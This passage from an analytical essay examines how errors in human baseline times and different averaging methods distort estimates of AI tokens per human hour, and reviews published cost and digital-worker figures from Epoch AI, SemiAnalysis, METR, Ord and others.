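|---|---|---|
| 1 | within a factor of 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.47 |

After only seven tasks, the shared error is larger than the error from differences between tasks. Going from 100 tasks to 1,000 would therefore cost a lot and barely improve the estimate. A published interval based only on the differences between tasks would still shrink from 11% to 3%, wrongly suggesting that the estimate had become much more accurate.

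Some errors affect a group of tasks rather than all of them. If ten people each do ten tasks, one slow person makes ten of the human times too long. If half of the variance in baseline times comes from differences between people, the log error in the average is 0.18 with these ten people, more than twice the 0.078 for a hundred people doing one task each. An analyst who has the times but doesn't know who did each task can't tell which case applies.

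Token counts have shared errors as well. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a review of research on token use, cites a 2.5-fold range in the cost of a finished software feature across agent setups, for the same model and feature. A rate measured with a wasteful setup is too high for everyone who uses a more efficient one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cutting a full task specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task. GPT-5 also did worse on a version of *GDPval* with prompts 42% as long, because it struggled to work out the missing context. A benchmark with unusually complete instructions will therefore understate the tokens AI needs at work. It probably understates the human time as well, but the two errors cancel only if vague instructions slow people down by the same proportion.

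Errors in the human times do cancel in one useful case. If two AIs attempt the same task, the ratio of their rates is:

> k for A ÷ k for B = (T for A ÷ p for A) ÷ (T for B ÷ p for B)

Errors in human hours don't affect comparisons of models' token use on the same tasks. For example, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on one set of coding tasks. Human times matter when comparing AI with people, or AIs on different tasks. They also matter if one model can solve ten tasks that another can't, because the models' averages then cover different work.

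### Three ways to average

An analyst with many tasks can take the ordinary average of their tokens per human hour, take the geometric mean, or divide total tokens by total hours. Random error in the human times pulls the three apart. Imagine two tasks that both really take one hour and cost the AI 100,000 tokens. The recorded times are half an hour and two hours:

- The individual rates are 200,000 and 50,000, and their ordinary average is 125,000.
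- Their geometric mean is 100,000, which is correct.
- Total tokens divided by total hours is 200,000 ÷ 2.5 = 80,000.

Halving a human time adds more to its rate than doubling the time takes away, so the ordinary average comes out too high. Doubling a time adds more to the total hours than halving it removes, so the ratio of totals comes out too low. If the errors are log-normal, each method is off by a factor of e^(σ²/2), in opposite directions, and the gap between them is e^(σ²):

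| Source of the human times | Average of the rates too high by | Total ÷ total too low by | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four baselines per task | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| One baseline per task | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.84 |
| Estimates | 1.74 | 1.74 | 3.0 |

Two analysts with the same tasks, token counts and estimated times could therefore publish rates that differ threefold. Unlike random error, this gap doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows.

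The geometric mean avoids the problem, but it isn't always the right measure for an employer. If the recorded times differ because people work at such different speeds, the employer pays for all 2.5 hours, and the third method is biased only relative to METR's definition of human time. But if a researcher estimates 16 hours for a 4-hour task, nobody works the extra 12 hours, so a rate based on total estimated hours is too low. Multiplying that rate by 1.74 is a reasonable first correction if the estimates are too long as often as they are too short.

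The three averages also differ when every number is exact, because tasks differ in how many tokens they need per hour. Suppose a one-hour task takes 300,000 tokens and a nine-hour task takes 900,000. The rates are 300,000 and 100,000 tokens per hour, with an ordinary average of 200,000 and a geometric mean of 173,000. Dividing total tokens by total hours gives 120,000, because the long task counts nine times as much. Lijo constructs an example about time savings in which the choice of average reverses the conclusion. By the geometric mean, the typical task takes 10.5% longer with AI, but total working time falls by 10.4% because the AI speeds up long tasks and slows down short ones.

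Lijo recommends the ratio of totals because managers want to know what share of their hours they will save. This ratio also seems right for tokens if a company is handing over a whole body of work, as long as the analyst corrects for errors in the estimated times. The ordinary average of the rates is the hardest to justify because it gives a two-minute task as much weight as a two-week one, and a single human time that is much too short can dominate it.

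Tasks that the AI never solves are a problem for all three averages. Their rates are infinite, which makes the first two averages infinite as well. Leaving these tasks out selects for tasks the AI is good at, and it also discards some tasks the AI can do, since an AI with a 5% chance of success on each run fails all eight of its runs about two-thirds of the time. Erol and colleagues keep every task in the average by counting the cost of a human expert whenever the expert is cheaper than the AI. The result is a cost per task for a mixed workforce of humans and AI, and it has to be in dollars, so it can't be converted back into tokens per human hour.

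### Why long tasks can look cheap

People who forecast AI costs want to know whether longer tasks need more tokens per human hour. The natural test is to plot the logarithm of tokens per success against the logarithm of human time and fit a straight line. If the slope is 1, tokens grow in proportion to hours, so *k* is the same at every length. If the slope is below 1, *k* is lower for longer tasks.

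Random error in the human times flattens this line. Statisticians call the effect *attenuation*. If the true log hours have a standard deviation of *s*, the slope comes out as:

> measured slope = true slope × s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

With *s* at 1.5 and one baseline per task, the fraction is 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 0.61), or 0.79. With estimated times it is 0.67. An AI whose token use is exactly proportional to human time will therefore appear to get more efficient as tasks get longer. The table assumes that it really uses 200,000 tokens per human hour at every length and that a typical task takes an hour:

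| Recorded human time | Apparent tokens per human hour, one baseline | Apparent tokens per human hour, estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 269,000 | 316,000 |
| 1 hour | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 hours | 149,000 | 127,000 |
| 16 hours | 111,000 | 80,000 |

This happens because human hours are on one axis of the graph and in the denominator of the other. If a researcher estimates a 4-hour task at 16 hours, the mistake moves the task to the long end of the graph and also makes its tokens per human hour four times too low. Errors in the token counts scatter the points up and down but don't change the slope on average.

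Looking only at successful AI runs makes the flattening worse. Among tasks recorded at 16 hours, an AI is more likely to solve those that really take 4 hours, which use too few tokens for their recorded length. Counting only successful human attempts and giving the hardest tasks to the fastest people have the opposite effect, because both shorten the recorded times of long tasks. The measured slope could be close to 1 because several errors happened to offset one another.

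Attenuation may also partly explain why annotators' time estimates were only weakly related to token use on SWE-bench Verified in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (rank correlation 0.32). Among the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The paper attributes this to a gap between what people find complex and how much effort agents expend. That gap probably exists, but the annotators were guessing and nearly all of the tasks are short, which would also weaken the correlation. If true log hours on a benchmark like this have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the estimates have METR's error of 1.05, the measured slope falls to 37% of its true value. Even if an AI's effort tracked human time perfectly, it would then appear to depend on human time only weakly.

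An analyst who knows σ can undo the flattening by dividing the measured slope by the fraction in the formula. If that fraction is 0.79, a measured slope of 0.79 becomes 1. The correction is only as accurate as the value of σ, and a suite that mixes timed short tasks with estimated long ones needs a separate σ for each kind. Comparing only tasks with several baselines is safer, but few of those tasks are long.

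Some researchers compare costs across AIs instead of tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the price of completing a task at an AI's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. In a METR chart from 2025, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per human hour. Noise in task lengths could hide a trend like this at the frontier. METR's noise correction shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, which would raise the model's cost per human hour by 56% if the price of the task stayed the same. The correction was small for the earlier models that Ord compared, so errors in task length probably didn't create or hide much of that trend.

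### An error budget for fifty tasks

Suppose a company wants to know how many tokens replace an hour of its own engineers' time. It has 50 research-engineering tasks from an outside evaluator. Two contractors completed each of 30 tasks, and a researcher estimated how long the other 20 would take. An AI ran eight times on each task and succeeded in about half of those runs.

The geometric means are 600,000 tokens per success and 3 human hours per task, so the rate is 200,000 tokens per contractor hour. The company's analyst estimates that counting the contractors' failed attempts would lengthen the human times by perhaps 30%, and that the company's own engineers would probably need half as long as the contractors. With both adjustments, the human time is 1.95 hours per task and the rate is about 308,000 tokens per staff hour.

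These numbers and most of the errors below are invented. The random error in the human times comes from METR's noise model. The analyst also assumes that true rates vary between tasks with a log spread of 0.8, and that the researcher's estimates could all be off in the same direction with a log error of 0.3. This shared error counts for 0.12 because it affects only 20 of the 50 tasks.

| Source of error | Log error in the average | Share of the variance | What would reduce it |
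|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in human times | 0.11 | 4% | More tasks or more baselines |
| Random variation between AI runs | 0.05 | 1% | More tasks or more runs |
| Which 50 tasks the evaluator chose | 0.11 | 4% | More tasks of the same kind |
| Consistent bias in the estimates | 0.12 | 5% | Timing some of the estimated tasks |
| Adjustment for failed attempts | 0.15 | 7% | Records of the hours spent on failures |
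| Speed of staff relative to contractors | 0.50 | 79% | Timing the company's own staff |
| Total | 0.56 | 100% | |

The 80% range is a factor of 2.05 either way, or about 150,000 to 630,000 tokens per staff hour. Building 450 more tasks with the same mix of baselines and estimates would take the evaluator thousands of hours of contractor time. It would shrink the first three errors by a factor of about three but narrow the range only to a factor of 1.99.

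The company would do far better to have its own engineers complete 20 of the tasks the contractors already did. With one engineer per task, the error in the speed of staff relative to contractors falls from 0.50 to about 0.21, and the overall range narrows to a factor of about 1.5. This would take on the order of a hundred hours, most of them spent on a few long tasks. The tasks should vary in length, because an insider's advantage is probably larger on short tasks. They should also resemble the engineers' real work, because if all 20 are self-contained puzzles, the company will learn how skilled its engineers are but not how much their knowledge of its code speeds them up.

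## Published tokens-per-hour figures and what they assume

Most people who have published a figure for tokens per human hour needed it for something else, such as counting AI workers or forecasting electricity demand. They took the human hours from whatever source they had, and their figures range from 30,000 to over 100 million.

### Epoch AI's digital workers

Epoch AI's 2025 count of "digital workers" divides the number of tokens GPT-5 handles in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day. It covers only tasks that AI can already do.

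Epoch AI estimated the daily token count in two ways. The first used OpenAI's capacity for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100 chips, which was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second used ChatGPT's volume of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus 25% for other software that uses the model, that makes 20 trillion. The combined estimate was 19 trillion.

Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens is for tasks that take a person an hour. Only a footnote on prices makes this clear, because the main text could mean per task or per hour. Epoch AI multiplies the range by eight to get 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour working day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens match a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

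The human hour here is METR's, so it is an hour of work by a skilled contractor who was new to the project and succeeded at the task. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether failed AI runs count. GPT-5's time horizon was 2.3 hours, so it probably failed about a third of the time on hour-long tasks. If the range covers tokens per attempt, the number of workers should be about a third lower.

Using maintainers' hours changes the count much more. On the four issues in METR's own code, maintainers were between 5.65 and 18.6 times as fast as contractors:

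| Whose hours | Tokens per workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million |
| Maintainers, 5.65 times as fast | 4.5–45 million | 420,000–4.2 million |
| Maintainers, 18.6 times as fast | 15–150 million | 130,000–1.3 million |

The lower rows show how sensitive the count is, but they aren't better estimates, because the ratios come from four small fixes that needed far more context than METR's main tasks do.

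Epoch AI bases another figure on the speed of human thought rather than on a task. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 30,000 tokens an hour and 240,000 over eight hours. That would give 80 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods because it didn't know how many GPT-5 tokens equal one "human token", and got a median of 7 million workers with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies about 340,000 tokens per human hour. The thinking-speed figure seems much weaker than the task-based one, since a token of thought and a token of model output don't necessarily represent the same amount of work.

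### Tokens per workday

A 2026 EA Forum post forecasting AI's electricity use originally put an eight-hour workday at roughly 40 million to 1.3 billion tokens, with a central value of about 140 million. A commenter replied that real office work seemed to take 7 to 30 million a day. The author then cut the central value to about 10 million tokens and the price from $5 to $1 per million, which lowered the cost of an AI workday from $700 to $10. At Epoch AI's rate of $50 to $100 an hour, an engineer costs $400 to $800 a day, so the revision changed AI from about as expensive as a person to at least 40 times cheaper.

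The commenter's figure is based on *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The report lists jobs the firm's staff gave to agents, such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards and building financial models, and compares the token cost with the cost of equivalent human labour. The commenter judged by eye that eight hours of analyst work cost $7 to $30 in tokens, then divided by the firm's estimated average price of $0.99 per million tokens.

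The hours are the firm's own estimate of the time its junior staff would have needed, and nobody appears to have timed an analyst for this comparison. Nishball and colleagues add that some of the work wouldn't have been possible before. For that work, the human cost is money the firm would never have spent.

The firm's total usage is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 15 million tokens per human workday. The firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 240 million per working day, so each employee's agents would be doing the work of 16 people. The listed jobs may be unusually efficient, or much of the usage may go to work that nobody would have hired a person to do.

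The average price of $0.99 is far below the list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output because the agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and over 90% of that input comes from the cache at $0.50. With those proportions, 15 million tokens a day can become three very different rates:

| Tokens counted | Per workday | Per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 15 million | 1.9 million |
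| All except input read from the cache | 1.5 million | 190,000 |
| Output only | 50,000 | 6,200 |

Cached input could explain most of the apparent gap between the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI figures. Without it, the SemiAnalysis figure falls inside Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI doesn't specify which tokens its range includes, though it prices them all as output.

The treatment of cached input explains little of the gap between the SemiAnalysis figure and the original electricity forecast, which is about 16-fold at the midpoints, because both seem to count it. The choice of tasks probably matters more. SemiAnalysis gave its agents fairly routine office work, while the forecast had to cover harder work across the economy. For its high end, the forecast cites a METR chart on which one model reaches a time horizon of a few hours only when the limit on tokens per task is set in the tens of millions.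 Agents can finish many tasks well below that limit.

The estimate of human hours could easily be off by another factor of two. If the junior analysts would have needed half as long as the firm thinks, the range becomes 14 to 60 million tokens per workday, which overlaps with the original forecast.

### Session hours and machine hours

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, starts from RE-Bench, where agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an average eight-hour run. That is 3.7 million tokens per hour, or 62,000 counting only output. METR fixed the length of the session for both people and agents, so this rate does not measure how much the agent achieved compared with the person.

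To get a number of workers, Milkweed treats $80 of AI use as equal to 13 human hours. It apparently derived the 13 hours by dividing the average amount METR paid each expert, about $1,855, by the Google wage of $143.61 rather than the experts' own wage, which gives 12.9. The experts actually worked eight hours, and using that figure raises the AI cost per human hour from about $6 to $10.

Milkweed concludes that the world's AI chips could do 8 million hours of human work per hour, and compares this with a billion knowledge workers. The correction lowers the 8 million to about 5 million. The comparison also has a mistake in the opposite direction, because it leaves out that chips can run all week while people work about 40 hours of it. With both mistakes corrected, the chips would match about 20 million full-time workers.

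According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 "agent-workdays" for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August. This appears to mean that agents ran for about 25 hours per shift, with the typical researcher using four at once. The figure is easy to mistake for a human-hour rate, but it can't show how long people would have needed for the same work.

Here are the token figures in one unit, counting all tokens where the source allows it:

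| Estimate | Tokens per human hour | What the human hour is |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from thinking speed | 30,000 | An hour of nonstop thought |
| Epoch AI, from METR's tasks | 100,000–1 million | An hour of a METR contractor's time |
| SemiAnalysis spending | 0.9–3.8 million | An hour the firm thinks a junior analyst would need |
| RE-Bench agents | 3.7 million | An hour of a fixed eight-hour session |
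| Original electricity forecast | 5–160 million | An hour of a generic workday |

### Dollars per human hour

Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as METR lets it spend more on each task. On the chart's logarithmic axes, a constant cost per human hour is a straight line. The cheapest such line that touches a model's curve gives the model's best rate, which Ord calls its "sweet spot". Rates elsewhere on the curve are much worse:

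| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its horizon stops growing much | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 |
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |

Ord warns that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the older o1, so its cost figures for them may be several times too high.

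A later reanalysis of METR's data, posted on LessWrong, identifies a more basic problem. The chart shows the maximum a model may spend on any one task, and a model with a two-hour horizon also solves some much longer tasks. The cap has to be high enough for those, so dividing it by two hours overstates the hourly cost of a two-hour task. GPT-5 solved one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, while under Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range requires a budget of over $10. On tasks near each recent model's 50% horizon, successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share shows no upward trend from older models to newer ones.

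That objection seems right, so Ord's dollar figures are probably much too high. But the 3% figure is too low for an employer who also pays for failed runs. If those cost as much as successful ones, a 50% success rate raises it to 6%. The estimate also prices every token halfway between a model's input and output prices. That would be far too high for cached input, although the result was reasonably close on a few tasks where METR had recorded the exact cost.

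### Whether one rate can hold at every length

In a July note on ways to compare AI with people, METR (2026) gives the condition for a single rate. Plot a person's score on a task against what they have spent, and do the same for an AI. The ratio of their costs is the same at every score only if one curve is a stretched copy of the other along the spending axis. METR expects AI's curve to level off sooner on most tasks today, as in this invented case:

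| Score | Person's hours | AI's tokens | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 6.4 million | 800,000 |
| 0.8 | 16 | Never reaches it | Undefined |

METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is about 16 hours at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and on estimates by Claude Opus 4.6. The hours are recollections and guesses, but unlike METR's usual human times, they include work on failed ideas, which took up most of the contributors' time.

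Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of experiments. People became better value than the AI at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. At that budget, a human hour's worth of progress costs the same from the AI as from a person. The AI is cheaper below it and more expensive above it, so the rate changes within a single task. The test didn't include newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, which may do much better.

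Progress per hour of human work isn't constant either, and has fallen since the contest began. According to The Decoder, contributors have put in about $250,000 worth of work for a 33-fold speed-up. That is equivalent to about 350 successive 1% improvements at an average of only $700 each.

For tasks that an AI either passes or fails, the falling success rate is enough to change the rate. Suppose an AI with a two-hour horizon has a success rate of 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ 2)^0.6) on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and every attempt uses exactly 100,000 tokens for each of those hours:

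| Human time | Success rate | Tokens per human hour, counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% | 129,000 |
| 1 hour | 60% | 166,000 |
| 4 hours | 40% | 252,000 |
| 16 hours | 22% | 448,000 |

Tokens per attempt may not grow in proportion to human time in the first place. In the agent setup that *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* used, the full history goes back into the model at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens to the history, then after *n* steps the model has read:

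> total input tokens = a × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

With 1,000 tokens per step, 50 steps take about 1.3 million input tokens and 100 steps take about 5 million. Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples the input, even if the output only doubles. Agents that summarise or discard old history avoid much of this growth.

Random errors in the human times have the opposite effect, making long tasks appear to use fewer tokens per human hour than they do. A flat line on a graph of tokens per human hour could therefore result from several effects cancelling out.

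### Human time and difficulty for AI

Nguyen and Fithian provide the best evidence on whether an extra hour of human time means the same thing for AI at every length, though they measure difficulty instead of tokens. They used results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and fitted this curve:

> log odds of success = AI's ability − β × f(log₂ of human time)

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes it is a straight line, so every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, as long as it never sloped downwards. Their fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

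The bent line predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, as one would expect.

Part of the flat stretch may come from how METR times people, since reading the instructions and submitting an answer can take up much of a short baseline. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore involve very different amounts of work on the problem, which would weaken the link between human time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian assume the human times are sound, so their analysis can't test this.

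A task's difficulty for an AI also doesn't determine how many tokens it takes. Renaming a function in 200 files takes many tokens, but an AI will nearly always succeed. A puzzle with a misleading first step may take few tokens, but the AI will usually fail. If success rates barely change between 2 and 30 minutes, tokens per human hour depends almost entirely on tokens per attempt in that range. An AI that always succeeds with 50,000 tokens would use 1.5 million tokens per human hour on a 2-minute task and 100,000 on a 30-minute one. If its token use instead grew in proportion to human time, the rate would be constant. Nguyen and Fithian's results fit both cases.

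*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* provides the closest evidence on tokens, and it reports only a weak link between token use and annotators' time estimates. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Only three of the 500 tasks had estimates above four hours, so the results can't show how token use relates to time on day-long jobs. Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates, which suggests that token use rises with how difficult a task is for AI. But some of those tokens are waste, because the runs that used more tokens tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

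METR's data could support a better test, since they include total tokens for most runs. For one model in one agent setup, an analyst could check whether tokens per attempt correlate with human time, Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scores, or both. The analysis should include failed runs, treat the token count of any run that hit its limit as a minimum, and give more weight to tasks with several baselines. If difficulty strongly predicts tokens among tasks with the same human time, a single tokens-per-hour rate will be wrong for any job that is unusually easy or hard for AI.

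METR's longest task takes about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue beyond that, so a tokens-per-hour rate measured on today's tasks may not apply to a month of research, even if it works well for an afternoon of it.

### Cost as a share of human cost

The cost per task can rise without AI becoming less efficient, because the tasks may be getting larger. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that larger tasks take more work from anyone. An engineer costs eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, even when they work just as efficiently on both.

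Suppose an older model spends $2 on a one-hour task and a newer one spends $16 on an eight-hour task. If a person costs $144 an hour, both models cost about 1.4% of what the person would. On Greenblatt's view, the newer model has done a larger job at the same efficiency. Cost should be a concern only if progress depends on spending a growing *share* of the human cost, because that can't continue for long before people become cheaper.

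Greenblatt expects an AI's cost to rise in proportion to task size up to some limit, beyond which each further increase in size becomes much more expensive. Better models would raise that limit. The graphs in the post use invented data, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. The LessWrong reanalysis offers some support. The time horizon still doubled about every three months when successes counted only if they cost less than 1/32 of the human price, which is much the same rate as with no cap.

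In the comments, Ord replied that a new model can be better at every budget and still have a higher best rate per human hour than the old model, if that best rate falls on much longer tasks. Another commenter argued that benchmarks hide the problem because their tasks are well specified. On real projects, much of an engineer's time goes into finding out what the task is, and an AI without that knowledge may explore many more wrong approaches as the project grows.

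Greenblatt's distinction is useful, and the share of human cost is a better measure than the bill alone, but it depends just as much on the human hours. If the eight-hour task in the example takes a person four hours, the newer model costs 2.8% of the human price, not 1.4%. That is double the older model's share, and the error in the human time hid the increase. METR has mostly estimated the times of its longest tasks rather than measured them, and it thinks most of those estimates are too high, so a flat share on those tasks is weak evidence that costs are keeping pace with task length.
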